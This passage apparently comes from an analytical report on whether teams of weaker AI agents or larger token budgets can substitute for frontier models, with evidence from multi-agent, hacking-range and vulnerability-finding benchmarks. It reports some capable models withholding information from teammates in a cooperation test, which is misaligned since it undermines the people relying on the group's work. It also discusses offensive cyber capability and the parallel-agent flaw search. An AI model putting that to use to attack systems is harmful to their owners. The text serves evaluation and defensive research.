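In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the records of runs, and not of how much more often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The order of the arrangements still makes sense, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before combining the results, while an independent team includes it unchecked.

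The returns from using a team also fell once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a team then has less room to improve on the single agent but still needs as much coordination. On the two benchmarks added last, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule was right in 94% of cases about whether a team would help.

The statistical support is weaker than it looks. In the regression, the term for falling returns is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant is the single agent's own score, mainly because tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The 94% is also inflated, because any of four teams could beat the single agent and each score comes from only 20 tasks. A single agent with an unluckily low score would almost always seem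 to benefit from a team.

The full regression explains only about 37% of the variance in success rates. A much simpler version, with just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full regression correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases from the original data. For three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best.

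### Weaker teams against stronger single agents

Most of the study compares a team with a single agent running on the same model. To judge whether a team of weaker models can replace a single stronger one, it is more useful to compare those two directly, and the published scores for the two software benchmarks make this possible. Each team score in the table is the highest among the four arrangements.

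| Team of the weaker model | Stronger single agent | SWE-bench Verified (team, single) | Terminal-Bench (team, single) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | 35%, 40% | 30%, 30% |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 50%, 65% | 45%, 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40%, 50% | 20%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45%, 70% | 25%, 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55%, 75% | 35%, 60% |

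The weaker team won one of ten comparisons and tied two, even though choosing its best arrangement after seeing the results gives it an advantage. The win came on Terminal-Bench, where a team of GPT-5 mini agents that never communicated completed nine of 20 tasks against six, a difference that could easily be chance. The Claude comparison is perhaps the most relevant to open-weight models, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 about four months after Sonnet 4, and open-weight models lag the frontier by a similar amount. The Sonnet 4 teams fell 20 points short on one benchmark and 25 on the other.

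Teamwork narrowed some gaps between weaker and stronger models. GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the software repairs alone and 35% in a centralized or decentralized team, still short of the 65% that GPT-5 solved alone. GPT-5 reached 70% with its best team.

The result is probably different for financial research. Google's models were weaker on average than OpenAI's on the general index the study used, yet Google's centralized teams scored 74% and OpenAI's single agents scored 46.5%. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the three companies' figures for centralized teams don't average to the 63% reported overall, but the lead is large. Teams also did well at web research. A centralized team of Gemini 3 Flash agents scored 48% on BrowseComp-Plus, ahead of a single Gemini 3 Pro at 36% and about level with a single GPT-5.2 at 45%.

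All of these models are closed, and by late 2026 none of them is at the frontier.

### An 8B team and a 32B single agent

The main contrary result comes from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models to compare a team of agents with a single large agent. The team had an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters and three helpers, which searched the web, wrote and ran Python code, and read files. The helpers reported only to the orchestrator, which worked from a compact record of what the team had done. The single agent had 32 billion parameters and used the same tools directly. In the main comparison, the orchestrator and the single agent could write out their reasoning before acting, but the helpers could not.

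| Test | 8B single agent with tools | 8B team | 32B single agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, research questions | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA, science questions | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue, multi-hop questions | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team came close to a model four times its size on four of the five tests and beat it on one. It was faster, at 8.5 seconds per question versus 34.3. The compact record saved tokens compared with a single agent, which rereads the full history at every turn. So a team doesn't have to be more expensive than one agent.

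The scores are weaker evidence for teamwork than they seem. On GAIA, the 8B agent without helpers answered only two fewer of the 165 questions correctly than the 32B agent, so the team had only a small gap to close. Most of the improvement came from the tools, which raised the single 8B agent's score from 8.5% to 21.8%.

On AIME, the orchestrator stopped calling its helpers once it could reason first, so the ten-point lead over the larger model did not come from several agents working together. The record of earlier steps seems to have mattered much more. Without it, the 8B system's score dropped from 55.0% to 36.7%. The lead is also only six problems, since AIME has 60.

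The abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* on the ICLR 2026 conference website claims that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents. The full paper claims only that they can, which fits the scores better.

A separate experiment on the same GAIA questions, reported in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), gave similar results. A centralized team of 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored 22.4%, the same as a single 14-billion-parameter agent. But a single 8B agent scored 23.0%, so model size made almost no difference between 8B and 14B. The centralized arrangement helped the 4B model but slightly hurt the 8B and 14B models, and debate cut the 14B model's score to 7.9%. With 0.6B models, no arrangement scored above 2.4%.

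GAIA suits teams because its questions break down into subtasks, such as finding a fact on the web, reading a spreadsheet and running a calculation. Each subtask produces a short result that the orchestrator can use without knowing how the helper got it. That is why the size of the helpers hardly mattered. With an 8B reasoning model as orchestrator, helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters gave GAIA scores of 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6%.

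Scores of 23% are also very low for GAIA. *AgentOrchestra* (2025) reports 93.3% on the GAIA validation questions for a system in which a planning agent directs several specialists. Matching a 32B model on GAIA is therefore far short of matching a frontier agent.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular software frameworks for agent teams. They read 150 of the records closely and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The first group is system design problems, such as agents disobeying the task or their assigned role, repeating finished steps or losing the conversation history. The second is misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification, withholding information or ignoring what another agent has said. The third is failure to verify the work.

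A stronger model might make some of these mistakes less often, such as disobeying its instructions. But it can't use information it never received, so better models alone won't remove all of them. Some of a weak team's failures come from poor organization, which its user could fix.

How teams fail depends on how they are arranged. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), every agent has its own private context, which rules out problems such as a lost shared history but introduces others. For example, a team may never discover that one of its members has the ability it needs. In the Google and MIT study, an orchestrator lowered the rate at which agents left out facts they had already established, from at least 15.8% for single agents to 8.3%. The hybrid teams had the most complicated communication rules, and coordination failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments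 affected 12.4% of their work, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

Coding seems especially hard to divide among agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that the overhead of coordination often cancels out the benefits of collaboration, although only two of those papers were mainly about teams.

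### Adding more agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, increased a team from one agent to 32. Their title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software engineering, in which he observed that adding people to a project can make it less productive. The agents ran on Kimi K2, a Moonshot model, and built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. As the team grew, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total number of tokens rose throughout.

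Wu and colleagues call the lowest point the optimal team size, but it isn't necessarily the size that produces the best work. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a project needs F tokens of shared work whatever the size of the team, that each agent adds c tokens of its own, and that communication adds dn². The tokens per agent are then:

F/n + c + dn

This is lowest at n = √(F/d), which is eight if F is 64 times d. The formula does not include the quality of the finished software, and this part of the study did not measure it. A user who wants the lowest bill would choose one agent, but choosing for quality would require knowing whether the later agents improved the result.

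Wu and colleagues compared the quality of work by a team of agents and a single agent on five web applications. The team, made up of a coordinator and specialists, completed 85.7% of the required functions, while the single agent, Claude Code, completed 82.0%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer.

In the Google and MIT study, Kim and colleagues ran a small test with up to nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. The researchers also fitted a formula in which the number of turns grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with seven for one. That prediction is extrapolated from much smaller teams,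 and it may not apply to large software projects with largely independent parts.

### Which tasks suit a team

How much each agent needs to know about the others' work would explain these results fairly well. Financial research and GAIA questions consist largely of tasks that can be described in one paragraph and answered in another, such as checking a company's debts. In PlanCraft, every action changes what the next one should be, so a second agent has to wait for the first or work from outdated information.

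Software repair can be only partly divided among agents. Several agents can search a large program at once, but the repair itself has to be consistent, and a single good agent already solves most of the benchmark. Building a new web application is easier to divide, for example between the database and the pages users see, as long as the agents agree on how the parts connect.

Difficulty alone doesn't predict whether a team will help. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1. Teams did best on Finance Agent and worst on PlanCraft, yet the two benchmarks had nearly the same score, 0.41 and 0.42. The score also depends partly on how badly teams did, so it couldn't independently explain their results.

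When a text is long, a weak model can also gain from dividing it among fresh agents, as it did with the transaction ledgers. This may be the best argument for teams of weak models, but it applies only when the notes between agents can be short.

### Whether stronger models coordinate better

There is little sign so far that good teamwork requires a frontier model, which would add to the disadvantage weak models already have. In the Google and MIT regression, more capable models did better in general, but there was no significant interaction between a model's capability and the efficiency of coordination.

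*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found a case in which a weaker model did better than a stronger one. It tested groups of agents that were instructed to maximize the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and a small reward for sharing helped such models. Models that failed for lack of skill roughly doubled their performance when given an explicit protocol, which is an easy improvement for the user of a weak model. Both OpenAI models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

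The evidence is divided on whether the stronger model in a mixed team should be the orchestrator. Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator matters most, but they base this mainly on the effect of letting it reason before acting, and a larger orchestrator helped only moderately. In the Google and MIT study, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one with all three companies' models. The results may differ because of the workers' tasks, since a GAIA helper makes one short call, while a BrowseComp-Plus worker has to run its own search. GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano workers scored 19% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 34% when GPT-5 filled every role.

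## Measurements of long runs and large token budgets

A user can also give one agent a much larger token budget instead of using a team. A single agent can't misread messages from other agents, but it has to make good use of the extra tokens. Most measurements of this approach come from AISI, which has tested agents in runs of up to 100 million tokens.

### Capability curves

A capability curve, of the kind METR uses, plots an agent's success rate against the number of tokens it has used. To draw one, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score. On a pass-or-fail task, a successful run counts as 0 before that point and 1 afterwards, and the curve is the average over all runs. For example, if an agent solves one of four tasks after 1 million tokens, another after 8 million, and never solves the other two, its curve rises to 25% at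 1 million tokens and 50% at 8 million.

A curve of this kind can't fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. This makes it similar to coverage, and a user needs a verifier to get the same result in practice. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that if the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent could do.

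AISI and the security company Irregular measured such curves on short, separate hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds three points, the next three take another 10 million tokens, and the three after that another 20 million. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. With the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

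On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell as the token budget grew, because more runs succeeded, then rose because the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong. Someone using a cheap model would probably do best to stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start a new one.

### Ten times the tokens on a simulated network

AISI's best-known long test is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Newer models also completed more steps on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months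 later, averaged 9.8.

Even with the full 59% gain, GPT-4o would have completed only 2.7 steps with 100 million tokens, seven fewer than Opus 4.6 completed with 10 million. As a rough estimate, if every further tenfold increase in tokens added one more step, GPT-4o would need about a quadrillion tokens to match Opus 4.6's result.

The result is very different for a slightly older model. A model that gains 59% from a budget of 100 million tokens instead of 10 million needs to complete only 6.2 steps on the smaller budget to match the 9.8 that Opus 4.6 completed on it. In a later AISI test, Claude Opus 4.5, released three months before Opus 4.6, got about as far on 100 million tokens as GLM-5.2, which stalled after step 11. So a tenfold budget seems to have made up for three months of progress, but only when Opus 4.6 was limited to 10 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 also gained 59% from the larger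 budget, it would complete 15.6 steps and be ahead again.

The claim that there is no plateau also needs qualification, because McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on the same network and found that two had levelled off before 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off when it was already completing most of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off at far fewer steps, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

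### Whether the gap widens with the budget

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens, and that a larger budget therefore widens their lead over older models. Its evidence includes time horizons at an 80% success rate on the short hacking tasks, for the current frontier and one other recent model.

| Token budget per task | Current frontier | Other recent model | Difference | Ratio |
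|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about 2 hours | about 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 3.0 |
| 50 million | about 14 hours | about 4 hours | 10 hours | 3.5 |

The gap grew more than sevenfold in hours but hardly changed as a ratio, and the small increase in the ratio could easily be due to error. The longest task in the set takes a human expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that only six tasks take eight hours or more, and that without a tight limit the best models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated.

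The ratio is more useful than the difference for judging substitution. If the weaker model's horizon grows smoothly between the two budgets, it reaches two hours with about 16 million tokens, about six times as many as the frontier model needed to get that result on the small budget. If growth continued at the same rate, matching the frontier model's 14-hour horizon would take about 400 million tokens, or eight times as many as the frontier model used. At least for these two models and tasks, the weaker model seems to need more tokens to reach the same horizon, rather than to have stopped improving.

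A wider comparison supports AISI's conclusion better. For models from the past year, AISI found that the frontier's time horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A model that trails the frontier by a given number of months therefore has a larger gap in time horizon at the larger budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the small budget, which was AISI's estimate before the strongest models of spring 2026, a seven-month lag means a 2.8-fold gap at the small budget and a 5.2-fold gap at the large one.

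Whether the pattern holds beyond hacking depends on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues estimated three changes between the oldest and the newest models they tested, which were released about a year apart:

| Benchmark | Change in share of tasks within reach | Fewer output tokens per solved task | Link between release date and gain from extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | +49 points | 4.0 times | 0.94 |
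| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | +63 points | no clear change | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench, command-line work | +25 points | 1.5 times | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | +4 points | 1.2 times | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | +19 points | no clear change | 0.07 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | +10 points | 2.0 times | −0.07 |

The last column is a rank correlation. It would be 1 if each newer model gained more from extra tokens than every older one, and 0 if release date made no difference. Newer models clearly gained more on the first three benchmarks, but there is little sign of this on the others.

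The first two columns show why a larger budget could only partly make up for using an older hacking model. The newest model used a quarter as many output tokens on tasks it could solve, which a user can offset by giving an older model four times as many. But about half of all the tasks were ones that only the newest model could solve, even though the older models had up to 50 million tokens per run. Older models might solve some of those tasks with a still larger budget, because all ten models were still improving at the limit. The estimate for FrontierMath is uncertain because the test set had only twelve problems.

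Software repair is the most favorable case for an older model. On SWE-Bench Pro, all the models could solve nearly the same tasks, and the newer ones mainly solved them more consistently. An older model can partly make up for that difference by retrying.

### Longer tasks and greater effort

An agent that uses ten times as many tokens may be doing a task ten times as large or using ten times as many tokens on the same task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two by comparing the agent's costs with a person's. If a two-day job costs twice as much as a one-day job for both the agent and the person, the agent's cost relative to the person's hasn't changed. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from raising that relative cost.

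Much of the rise in AISI's curves probably comes from larger tasks. Across its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens needed grew with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. This held even for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. No model completed all of The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a failure at 10 million is weak evidence about a model's ability.

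The substitution argument depends on the other kind of gain, where a weaker model spends more than a stronger one on the same task. Redwood Research expects every model to have a range of task lengths within which its cost grows about as fast as a person's, and beyond which each further gain costs much more. Better models would extend that range. Redwood's curves illustrate this expectation with invented data, not measurements.

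For tasks that are easy to check, Redwood suggests that doubling the length of task an agent can complete might take eight times as much computing once returns have worsened. At that rate, closing a 3.5-fold gap in time horizon would take about 43 times as many tokens, compared with the eight times estimated from AISI's figures. A weaker model would reach these worse returns first, on tasks where a frontier model still gets normal returns.

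### When a run stops being productive

On some benchmarks, larger budgets made almost no difference. On HealthBench, where models answer medical questions without tools, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens also added only 0.3 points. By contrast, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath.

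Many agents started repeating their answers before they used up their tokens. The test software stopped a run when the agent gave three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of the runs on every benchmark in the main experiment except TerminalBench, where it ended about two thirds. A higher token limit would not have changed those runs.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that train other models. Most of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On a set of school mathematics problems, the last 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks that needed a different strategy, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their original one.

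Instead of one long run, a user can split the same token budget among several fresh runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. The gain was 6.3 points on TerminalBench and only 2.8 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where the short runs pulled ahead only near the largest budgets. On these three benchmarks, an agent seems to need about 0.5 to 3 million tokens per attempt before extra attempts are worthwhile.

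On all five benchmarks, older models gained more than newer ones from replacing one long run with several short runs. On FrontierMath, some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Restarting therefore helps weaker models more, but the user still has to identify which run succeeded.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out when starting a new attempt becomes a better use of tokens than continuing the current one. They used tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, and rated results on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose one user keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m attempts by the same agent. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first user wins with probability n/(n + m), or odds of n to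 m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points.

The researchers ran four agents, including one based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, for up to 100 million tokens per task. At first, several improved by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate on average, so another independent attempt would have helped more than continuing. On a puzzle about packing shapes, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 89%.

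The 400-point rule compares an agent with copies of itself, so it doesn't give the number of weaker agents needed to equal a stronger one.

### Open-weight models in AISI's tests

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models used both short tasks and long runs. The short tasks were 70 hacking problems at four levels of difficulty, from technical novice to expert, with five attempts per problem and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by six to ten months.

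AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 problems. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. Raising the budget twentyfold helped both open-weight and closed models, so it did not shorten the lag between them.

On The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and through step 11 it was an adequate and cheaper substitute for Opus 4.6. After that, its curve flattened while the curve for Opus 4.6 kept rising, which is METR's less favorable case. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best hacking model of its time.

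The comparison of costs pairs each open-weight model with the closed model it matched on short tasks:

| Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $1.19 | $0.28 |

The seventy-to-one ratio of runs that makes the substitution argument look so strong applies only to DeepSeek. The price of one Opus run buys fewer than two runs of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight hacking model at the time. Users therefore had to choose between a capable open-weight model and an extremely cheap one. For tasks it could reliably solve, DeepSeek still cost only about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5.

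These costs use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It considers the long runs weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

### Kimi K3 and its successors

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average with 100 million tokens, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the whole attack, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten.

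Retries can improve on a result of one success in ten runs. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, twelve runs give it a better than 70% chance of at least one complete attack. But one success in ten is compatible with any true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, so reaching that chance could take as few as three runs or as many as several hundred.

The other part of the assessment gives less reason to expect retries to help. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each with a series of milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Those models reached the highest milestone on an average of 20 tasks, whereas Kimi K3 never reached it. If all the tasks were equally hard, no successes in 41 tasks would still be consistent with a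 success rate of up to about 7%, so retries might eventually help, but nothing in the results suggests that they would.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some problems in a long-task suite on which every publicly tested model had scored 0% at the end of 2025. Irregular thinks the leading closed models are ahead less because they know more than because they are better at staying on task, recovering from setbacks and finishing the job. Restarts and better organization could make up for some of that difference, but the ExploitBench scores suggest that Kimi K3 also lacked some of the skill needed.

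Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not help measure the lag, because a low score would partly reflect Moonshot's decision to weaken the model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also reports that decision. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index.

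Closed models have meanwhile been given harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, even with retries. This gap is hard to explain by a difference in reliability alone.

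Electronic circuit design shows a similar result to hacking. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748 with 11.2 million tokens per task. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, used about three times as many tokens (34.5 million) but scored only 0.478.

### Trading training for tokens

A more general question is how many extra tokens can replace a given amount of training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could cut training compute by about a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much compute when the model runs. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked this estimate against published test scores to find out whether limits on training would still restrict what AI models can do if users can run them for longer.

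He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude (25-fold), but his token counts give a ratio of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is still within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed.

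At the prices in AISI's tests, a 14-fold increase in tokens would be affordable with DeepSeek but not with GLM-5.2. The exchange rate is very uncertain because it comes from one score on one test, the groups contain different models, and outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most closed models.

Training and tokens can also substitute for each other only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that, for a given amount of training, scores stopped improving past a certain number of tokens, so no token budget would bring the less-trained models up to the highest scores. Villalobos and Atkinson similarly argue that extra training brings diminishing returns if the model can't use more tokens when it runs.

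The cleanest comparison in his data is between two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much computing to train and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Each estimate comes from only two settings per model, low and high reasoning effort, so small differences between benchmarks mean little.

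Running the smaller model saves less computing than its size suggests. It uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and the larger one uses 5.1 billion, so the same amount of computing produces only about 40% more tokens, far short of a 14-fold increase.

The larger model's advantage per token was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. Extra tokens are therefore a poor replacement for training when the task is hard and a better one when it is easy, as Ruiloba Portilla writes in his summary. He writes the opposite in his closing discussion, that the substitution works best on harder, longer tasks, but the measurements support his summary.

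### Why some curves flatten and others don't

Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every period he examined, whereas AISI's curves for hacking often rise until the tokens run out. This is partly because AISI's budgets were much larger. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts appear to be totals for a whole test, so 1.6 million tokens over the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond is only about 8,000 per question. AISI's agents had thousands of times as many for a single task.

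The tasks also differ in whether later tokens bring new information. A hacking agent can try something, see the result and change course, but a model answering a science question can only reconsider its reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters did best on competition mathematics with about 12,000 tokens and got worse with more. HealthBench fits this explanation, since its curves stayed flat even in AISI's experiments.

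The two kinds of curve also measure different things. AISI follows the same model as its budget grows and counts a success at any point in the run. Ruiloba Portilla sorts finished tests by the number of tokens used and averages the ten best scores in each range. The mix of models changes from one range to the next, and a model may use many tokens because it is struggling. His curve can therefore fall even if each model would improve with a larger budget.

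Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, the method best suited to cheap models. His plateaus apply to a model that thinks for longer and gives one answer, so they do not rule out gains from many attempts with a good verifier. AISI's curves tend to overstate the gains for open-ended work, because on the hacking tasks the agent finds out whether it has succeeded.

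## Tests on finding software vulnerabilities

Finding software flaws seems well suited to many cheap agents, because a big program has thousands of places to look and the agents can search them separately. An attacker who starts from a program's code must search it for suspicious places, recognize a flaw in one of them, and build a working attack, called an exploit. A dispute in 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview produced evidence on all three tasks, much of it from companies with a commercial interest.

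### What Anthropic announced

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers. Some were in every major operating system and web browser, and the model had found nearly all of the zero-days without human steering. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software before similar models became common.

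*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which Mythos first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Separate agents then each took one file, starting with the highest-ranked, and received a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. They could run the program to test their suspicions, and a final agent checked their reports. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

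So Anthropic was also using many parallel agents. The dispute is about whether those agents have to run on a frontier model.

Mythos showed its clearest improvement over earlier models in building exploits. It built working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues claimed a smaller advantage in finding flaws. They called Opus 4.6 "extremely competent" at that task and advised defenders to start using such models immediately.

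Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic withheld the details. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how often Mythos reported flaws in sound code. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits if customers believe only its best model can do this work.

### AISLE's test and the thousand detectives

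AISLE sells a competing system that finds and repairs flaws using models from several developers, so it benefits if customers believe the opposite. Within two days of the announcement, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported a test of small and cheap models on two of Anthropic's examples. He gave each model only the function containing the flaw and some background, then asked for a security assessment.

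All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, one of Anthropic's main examples. The smallest, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, used 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code secure.

From this, Fort argues that a user can make up for a weaker model by scanning everything. He writes that "a thousand adequate detectives" who search everywhere find more bugs than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

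A simple formula shows when that would be true. Let d be the chance that the cheap model detects a flaw in code it reads, and D the same chance for the frontier model. Let s be the share of all flaws that lie in the code the frontier model can afford to read. The cheap model reads everything, so it finds more flaws if:

d > s × D

If D is 90% and the frontier model reads a randomly chosen tenth of the code, s is 10% and the cheap model needs to detect only 9% of flaws. But Anthropic's agents started with the most suspicious files. If 80% of the flaws are in the tenth they read, the cheap model has to detect 72%. The formula also treats all flaws alike. If the cheap models consistently miss flaws like the one in OpenBSD, reading more code won't help them find those.

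### False alarms on corrected code

A model that reports a flaw in every function would have passed the FreeBSD test. A reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired function. Fort then tested the models on both versions and added the results to his article. The table shows the six models with three runs on each version, along with Fort's grades for the OpenBSD test.

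| Model | Detected the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on corrected code | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | D |
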